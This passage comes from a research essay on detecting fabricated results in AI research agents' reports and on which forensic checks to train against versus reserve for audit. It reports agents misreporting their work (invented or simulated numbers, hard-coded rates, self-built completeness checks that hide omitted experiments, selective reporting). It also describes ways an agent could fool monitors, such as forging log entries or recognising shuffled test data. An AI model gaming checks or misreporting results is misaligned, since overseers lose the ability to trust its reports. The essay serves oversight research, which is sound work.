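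In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. They reviewed the agents' raw model calls and all committed code, and found no significant reward hacking, which they defined as hiding or misrepresenting experiments or data to support a more compelling conclusion. The agents also supplied code to reproduce every result.

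The same model failed the integrity check on all 15 of its submissions to *Into the Unknown*, and in 12 of them its numbers contradicted the evidence. This is compatible with what Kirgis and colleagues found, because they were looking for misrepresentation that made the results more impressive, while the judge failed a submission for any mismatch on its list. None of the 15 submissions contained hard-coded results. A reviewer who wasn't tracing every number could also miss a baseline's score in the wrong row.

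Two cases can't establish that reward hacking is rare. Even if it occurred in half of all such projects, there would be a one in four chance that two projects would both be free of it. But the case studies show that a frontier agent can work for days on an open problem and report disappointing results without inventing better ones. They are evidence against assuming that false numbers in agents' papers are usually deliberate.

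### Telling honesty from consistent fabrication

In the breathing-exercise example, a GRIM penalty could reduce the failure rate to zero whether the agent learned to report its real mean or a false one that passes, such as 4.85. To find out which it learned, the developer can run the provenance checker and FabScore on reports from before and after training, as long as neither tool contributed to the reward. No one seems to have tried this, but how the tools work suggests what they would find.

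| What the agent does after training | GRIM | Provenance checker | FabScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the real mean | Passes | Often can't certify it | Verifies it if the evidence is complete |
| Types in an invented 4.85 | Passes | Rarely certifies it | Finds a conflict with the saved results |
| Takes 4.85 from another measurement | Passes | Usually doesn't certify it | Finds a conflict with the saved results |
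| Simulates ratings that average 4.85 | Passes | Can certify it | Can find the simulation in the code |

If the GRIM failures disappear while the share of unsupported numbers stays the same, the penalty has taught the agent to pass the check. If both fall, the agent has probably become more accurate. The developer should measure the unsupported share by tracing a random sample of numbers by hand, because the certified share could also rise if the agent merely labelled its files better.

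In the last row, the agent controls the logs. The provenance checker accepts any entry in a result file as evidence, so an agent that can write files can pass by creating an entry with the right value and a suitable label. The agents in *Into the Unknown* had little reason to do this because nothing rewarded them for passing this checker, but a provenance penalty would give an agent a reason. Random checks can remove the incentive to fabricate numbers only if they detect the fabrication, and a checker that relies on the files would miss it if the log were forged.

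The training system could instead record every program's output where the agent can't change it. That would stop the agent from typing a false result into a log. But a protected log could still contain the mean of simulated ratings, so someone still has to read the code. FabScore checked the code for a paper that reported a success rate of 85.5%. The evaluation script started from a fixed rate of 0.85 and added random noise, although the paper defined success as the share of trials in which the system reached its goal. Simulated or hard-coded values like these accounted for 44.6% of the fabricated experiments.

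Logs can be misleading even when an agent isn't trying to deceive. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of the program that launched its runs. It then built a completeness check from that program's list, so the check missed the omitted experiments and reported 41 of 41 runs finished. Lee and colleagues found similarly lenient self-checking in 58 of the 64 agent records they inspected.

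### Selective reporting

An agent can also mislead readers with true, correctly attributed numbers. Suppose it tests the useless breathing exercise on 20 separate groups and reports only the best result. At the usual threshold of p < .05, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will show a significant effect. That result passes every forensic check, and its log and code are genuine. Haldane's student also reported selectively when he left out the mice with the loose cage door.

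Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe InnovationEval, a study by the research organisation Epoch AI in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all. Once Epoch removed the selection that its rules didn't allow, little of the claimed improvement remained.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) found that this bias can be built into a research system. The study gave two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, an invented task of classifying sequences of coloured shapes. In both, the step that decided which experiments to report could see the scores on the final test data. It favoured experiments with high test scores even when their training or validation results were weak.

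Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to detect this and three other flaws, such as badly chosen benchmarks. It was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, and 74% when also given the logs and code. To catch selective reporting, the logs must include the runs that the agent left out of the paper. A provenance check that starts from the reported numbers won't reach those runs, and an agent that controls its own logs can delete the other 19 groups.

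## Proposals for dividing checks between training and audit

No single check catches every kind of false report. GRIM misses simulated data, and a provenance check that starts from the reported numbers misses experiments the agent left out. A developer will therefore want several checks and must decide which to use in training and which to keep for audit. AI safety researchers have debated the same decision for deception detectors, with proposals ranging from training on none of them to training on every one available.

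### Training on none, all or some

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sets out the strictest rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). He would have developers train an AI only on its output, never on the method that produced it or on the technique they use to find out what the AI was doing, such as reading its chain of thought. Training on the technique teaches the AI to defeat it, so developers lose their means of noticing misbehaviour when they most need it.

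This rule is hard to apply to forensic checks. GRIM examines the report, which is the agent's output, so the rule as written allows a GRIM penalty. But the reason for the rule applies to any check that a developer relies on to find misbehaviour. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the alignment researcher John Wentworth opposes training even against detectors of bad outputs, because it also rewards bad behaviour that looks good.

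The strict rule may not fully protect a reserved check either, since training on outputs alone can obscure a model's reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* attributes this partly to models writing their answers after their reasoning. Safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer also reinforces that reasoning. A research agent writes its code and notes before its report, so a penalty on the report could change the files that a reserved provenance check reads.

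The LessWrong post also cites evidence for training against a strong and varied set of detectors. Anthropic researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hide security flaws in code. The model used its reasoning to devise subtler flaws when a monitor saw only the code, and to argue that the flaws were harmless when the monitor also read the reasoning. When the researchers used both monitors, any reasoning that helped the model also exposed it. In an experiment by the safety organisation FAR, models lied more than 85% of the time after training against a detector that caught fewer than about 70% of lies. They lied less than 25% of the time when the detector caught more than about 80%.

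GRIM's 80% catch rate at N = 20 seems adequate by FAR's standard. But simulated data pass GRIM, GRIMMER and statcheck, so using all three would not make the set of checks more varied. Anthropic's two monitors take different inputs, and the closest equivalent for a research agent would be to pair a consistency check on the report with a check on the code and logs.

The post's author favours using some detectors in training and keeping others in reserve. Ideally, the easiest ways to evade one training detector would trigger another training detector and several reserved ones. However, the author thinks that training on all the detectors might also work if they were diverse enough.

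Bronson Schoen, whose comment the post quotes, considers a held-out detector essential. If developers train against a model's internal activations and no longer detect the bad behaviour, the obvious possibility is that it persists but no longer shows in the activations either. Schoen also expects developers to assume that a useful method is safe until someone proves otherwise. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replied that a held-out detector does not have to be of a completely different type, since one kind of probe may still work after another has failed.

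A reserved check can also enter training by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed chains of thought to the training signal. One went unnoticed for a long time and affected several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even a small leak could matter. Redwood Research's review of a similar accident at OpenAI describes a hypothetical case in which a faulty grader marks 1.5% of attempts and penalises 0.1% of those, or 0.0015% of the total. The penalised attempts happen to be the ones where the model mentions misaligned goals, so it learns not to mention them. OpenAI staff consider this unlikely.

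### When a penalty reduces hidden fabrication

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares the benefit of training with the risk of selecting for concealment. A scheming model pursues aims that it hides from its developers, and the monitor is a detector for this. Training might produce three kinds of model:

- an aligned model, with probability A
- a weak schemer, which the monitor catches at least some of the time, with probability W
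- a strong schemer, which evades the monitor, with probability S

A penalty that eliminates weak schemers and has no other effect makes both the best outcome, an aligned model, and the worst, a strong schemer, more likely. If the initial chances of an aligned model, a weak schemer and a strong schemer are A, W and S, the chance of a strong schemer rises from S to S/(A + S). When A is 0.3, W is 0.6 and S is 0.1, that chance rises from 10% to 25%, and the chance of an aligned model rises from 30% to 75%.

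A penalty may also favour aligned models over strong schemers, or the reverse. The post measures this with R, the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers after training with the penalty, divided by the same ratio without it. The chance of a strong schemer after training is then S/(S + RA). This is no higher than S if

R ≥ 1 + W/A

In the example, R would have to be at least 3. The post's author sees little evidence that training works that well, so would not use the penalty. A larger W raises the threshold, so the more often a monitor detects scheming across different versions of a model, the more cautious developers should be about training against that monitor.

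The same arithmetic applies to the reports of a single research agent. In the breathing-exercise example, 80 of every 100 reports were honest, 16 contained fabrications that GRIM caught and four contained fabrications that passed. The threshold is 1 + 16/80 = 1.2. To reach it, the penalty must turn all 16 detected fabrications into honest reports, which raises the ratio of honest reports to undetected fabrications from 80:4 to 96:4. If eight become honest and the other eight become simulated datasets, the ratio is 88:12 and R is 0.37.

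Whether that result is bad depends on what the developer does with failed reports. Fabricated reports have fallen from 20 to 12, which is better for a developer who would have used all 100. But a developer who discards every report that fails GRIM used to keep four false reports out of 84 (4.8%) and now keeps 12 out of 100. The post makes a similar exception for developers who can't tolerate even weak schemers. They may accept more strong schemers in return for a better chance of an aligned model.

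Developers can measure these quantities more easily for fabrication than for scheming. One commenter on *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* points out that nobody can knowingly study a strong schemer, because by definition it looks the same as an aligned model. But someone who reads a research agent's code can find a simulated dataset that passed GRIM. To measure W, the share of reports that fail the check because of fabrication, the developer has to exclude honest slips and reading errors. The developer can separate A from S by tracing a random sample of the passing reports.

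Estimating R takes more work, because the developer has to trace reports from agents trained with and without the penalty. The developer would need several runs of each, because Zhou and Tao's results varied so much between random seeds. The post's author suggests estimating R by training against some monitors and evaluating with others, but warns that the result may not apply to situations that nobody measured.

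Another commenter doubts that developers have enough uncorrelated monitors for this. The commenter would keep monitors as far from training as possible, because training against a monitor ruins it as a measuring device and companies have an incentive to claim success whether or not they have succeeded. The author replies that it can still make sense to train against failures that are common and individually minor, because seeing the same failure again has little value. Most GRIM failures are common and individually minor.

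### Impossible values: correction or penalty

An impossible mean is an error whoever made it, so a developer has little reason to leave it in the report. The developer can return the report to the agent for correction or deduct reward for the error.

Suppose an agent reports a mean of 3.48 for 20 people and the developer sends the draft back. If the agent's saved output contains 3.45, the agent can correct the mistake by reporting that number. If it changes the mean to 3.50, which isn't in the output, it has fabricated a result. The developer has both drafts and the saved output, so they can tell which happened by looking up one number. Nuijten and Wicherts could not make this comparison in their study of journals. As long as the result of the comparison isn't used in the reward, training gives the agent no direct incentive to disguise a false correction.

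Correction doesn't change the agent's habits, so the developer has to keep running the check after training. Correction may also create some training pressure to pass the check, because an agent with a 60-minute limit saves time if its first draft passes and can spend that time on work that earns more reward.

A penalty can make the agent more careful even when no check is running, but it rewards a false result of 3.50 as much as a true result of 3.45. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes a simple penalty as fairly likely to teach misbehaviour that is hard to detect, and lists several alternatives, including self-distillation. In this method, the model finishes a task, sees the checker's verdict and writes notes on how it could have done better. A copy of the model uses these notes to write an improved response, and the developer trains the original model to produce that response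 without the notes.

For a GRIM failure, the improved response would be a report with the right mean. The developer would have to check the report against the saved output before training on it, or the agent might learn from one that gives a wrong mean, such as 3.50. The developer could instead derive a general principle from the failure, such as reporting only numbers that an analysis produced, and train the model to reason from it. This could discourage simulated data as well as invented means. The post cites no experiment that compares either method with a penalty for fabrication.

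Starting with correction seems better, because it shows how the agent responds to a flag before any reward depends on it. If nearly all the failures are slips that the agent corrects from its output, W is small and a modest penalty carries little risk. If the agent often replaces one invention with another, a penalty would reinforce that.

### Implausible values and surprising findings

A check for implausible values is much harder to use as a penalty, because it flags some true results. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 reports and fabricates 2% of them. The check flags 5% of the honest reports and 80% of the fabricated ones. The 80% figure is optimistic for this kind of test.

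| Reports | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Honest | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Three-quarters of the flagged reports are honest. Even if the check caught every fabrication, honest reports would still make up 49 of 69 flags.

With a penalty of 1, honest reports lose only 0.05 on average, but the whole loss falls on those with unusual findings. Suppose the check flags very large effects, and the agent tests a breathing exercise that really does greatly improve concentration. A positive result earns 1, so after the penalty the agent gets nothing for reporting the truth. It would get 0.4 for falsely reporting no effect, and 1 for understating the effect enough to pass the check.

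In an audit, the same check can help investigators choose which reports to examine. The 65 flagged reports contain 16 of the 20 fabrications, whereas 65 reports picked at random would contain about one. The 49 false alarms take up investigators' time, but they don't affect the agent's training. But the number of flags alone is a poor measure of the agent's honesty. If the agent fabricated nothing, the check would still flag about 50 reports in 1,000, typically give or take seven. In an audit of 100 reports, the expected number of flags would be 6.5 if the agent fabricated results at the same rate as before and five if it fabricated nothing, a difference far too small to notice.

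### Errors in reading the numbers

To run GRIM automatically, software has to find each mean and its sample size, and determine whether the data are whole numbers. In his bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature*, Pleunes (2025) tested whether a language model can find these details in an article. He wrote two programs in which the model extracts the numbers and ordinary code does the arithmetic.

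Pleunes's statcheck program worked well. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read 40 psychology articles three times each in 500-word segments, and Pleunes kept the most frequent output. After he excluded results that did not belong in the hand-coded comparison file, such as those with no p-value, the program had found 805 of 818 results, or 98.4%. The original statcheck found 61.2% in a larger version of the same collection, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because that version also included eight articles with results in tables that Pleunes's program could not read.

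The program also correctly classified 99.4% of results as consistent or inconsistent, if "p = .000" counts as an error. Four of its 64 flags were false alarms, three of them because it confused "less than" with "greater than". An agent probably couldn't evade this version by replacing commas with semicolons. The three readings cost about two cents per article, so checking all 1,936 reports from one pass through Faraday's training tasks would cost less than $40 if the reports were about as long as the articles.

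The GRIM program did badly, although it used the larger GPT-4o. In 30 articles with means that GRIM could test, the program flagged 104 means as impossible, but Brown and Heathers had marked only 20 of these as inconsistent in their own copies. It flagged another 13 in ten articles with no testable means. It missed 41 of the 61 means that Brown and Heathers had marked, 22 of them because they were in tables.

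Pleunes attributes most of the false flags to the model treating continuous measurements as whole-number data. A mean and its sample size are often several paragraphs apart, and the model also sometimes mismatched them. Brown and Heathers didn't mark every inconsistency, so some of the 84 unconfirmed flags may be real errors. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might do much better.

If a developer deducted 0.1 for each of this program's flags, the 30 articles would lose an average of 0.35 each, including 0.28 for unconfirmed flags. The mistakes fall mainly on continuous measurements, so an agent could raise its reward by reporting fewer such measurements.

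A developer can avoid most of these reading errors by requiring the agent to submit a table with each mean, its sample size, the number of questionnaire items and the type of data. But an agent could then avoid the GRIM check by labelling whole-number ratings as continuous. To prevent this, the developer would have to specify the type of data in the task, before the agent has any results that might fail the check.

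### Changing the data instead of checking the report

In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) test whether an agent's conclusion depends on its data. They give the agent a dataset and a yes-or-no question and ask for an answer from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). They do this 100 times with the real data and 100 times after shuffling each column separately, which destroys any relationship between the columns.

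In both sets of runs, they also make small changes that shouldn't affect a competent analyst. They add irrelevant columns, replace or scramble the column names, or tell the agent that the answer is surely yes or surely no. The agent passes the Yes check if its average answer on the real data is reliably above 50. The Overlap check compares f, the distribution of its answers on the real data, with g, the distribution on the shuffled data:

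OVL = ∫ min(f(x), g(x)) dx

An overlap of 0 means the agent responds completely differently to real data and noise, and 1 means it responds the same way to both. Rewolinski and colleagues require an overlap below 0.2.

In a test of this approach with OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on 11 published datasets, five datasets passed both checks, five failed both, and one, about student-teacher ratios in schools, passed only the Yes check. The average answer for the school dataset was 55.8 and its overlap was 0.28. A mortgage dataset had a lower average, 53.5, but passed both checks because its overlap was only 0.10.

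Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that a yes is not well supported for six of the 11 datasets, although a single run could produce a yes for any of them. The agent's average answer was already no for five of the six, so this conclusion makes it sound less reliable than it was. The schools question was the only one where it leaned towards yes without clearly distinguishing the data from noise. Asking the agent how stable its answer was didn't help much, since its estimates had a correlation of 0.34 with the actual variation on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data.

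This kind of test could catch the consistent fabrication that GRIM misses, without the developer having to read the code. In the breathing-exercise example, the developer could swap the before and after ratings at random for each person, which removes any systematic improvement. Shuffling the two columns separately wouldn't remove it, because both averages would stay the same. An agent that ignores the ratings and simulates its own would report an improvement either way, so the two distributions would overlap almost completely. The test can also expose some selective reporting. When GPT-5.2-Codex gave a strong yes on shuffled data, it had sometimes tried several statistical methods and relied on the one with the lowest p-value.

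The test is a good candidate to keep for audit, partly because its errors differ from GRIM's and partly because it can take many runs. Most of the 11 classifications settled within five runs, but the three most ambiguous needed far more. Using the test as a training penalty could also make it ineffective. No column in a fully shuffled dataset is related to any other, which is rare in real data, so an agent could learn to recognise these datasets, report no findings on them, and fabricate results the rest of the time. Rewolinski and colleagues suggest that future work should find ways to remove the signal while keeping the other relationships realistic.

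The developer must be able to alter the data before the agent sees them, which is difficult if the agent runs its own experiments. The test would also miss a misattributed number that didn't affect the yes-or-no answer. Rewolinski and colleagues tested mainly one agent, on datasets that it may have seen in training.

### Responding to a failed audit

When a reserved check fails, the developer should first trace some of the failing reports, since the cause may be a reading error or a genuine but unexpected result. If the agent is fabricating, the developer can fix the cause, train against the failures or discard the agent.

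*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* proposes that developers ideally start by using the evidence to change the training process. For example, if an agent simulates data whenever an experiment crashes, the developer can allow it to report the crash. Yang and colleagues found far less concealment once their prompt no longer forbade agents to stop or report failure. If the judge favors positive results, the developer can raise the reward for honestly reported null results.

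Repairing the cause keeps the check out of the reward, but the audit has still influenced the training, so the next audit should use new tasks and preferably a second reserved check. The agent will still have the habits it learned before the repair, so the developer has to resume training from an earlier version. Going further back requires more retraining but removes more of those habits.

A check no longer works as an audit once the developer has trained the agent on its failures, whether by penalising them or by training on corrected versions of the failed reports. For probes, Nanda suggests training against one fixed probe and then building a new one for evaluation. A developer can't do this with GRIM, because a new copy would apply the same formula. Data perturbations can be varied, so the developer can train on one way of removing the signal and audit with another. A developer with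 two independent checks can also train against one and keep the other for audit.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* supports training against careless work and reward hacking more readily than training against scheming, and says developers should probably not deploy a model they catch scheming. Most fabrication by research agents looks more like reward hacking than scheming. But an agent that forges a log to get past a provenance check is closer to scheming, and training it further against that check would be risky.

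Discarding a failed agent and starting again preserves the audit best, because the developer only needs to learn that the agent failed. A commenter on the scheming post notes that if the attempts are independent, restarting only removes the models that fail. In the post's terms, R is 1. In MacDermott's pessimistic example, where a penalty turns every detectable failure into a hidden one, R would be about 0.1.

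The main drawback of restarting is losing the training run. This is a smaller loss for an agent like Faraday, which started from an existing language model, than for a frontier model trained from scratch. But restarting does little good if the judge's preference for positive results caused the fabrication. Another commenter suspects that models become weak schemers before they become strong ones, and prefers to discard the training environment along with the model.
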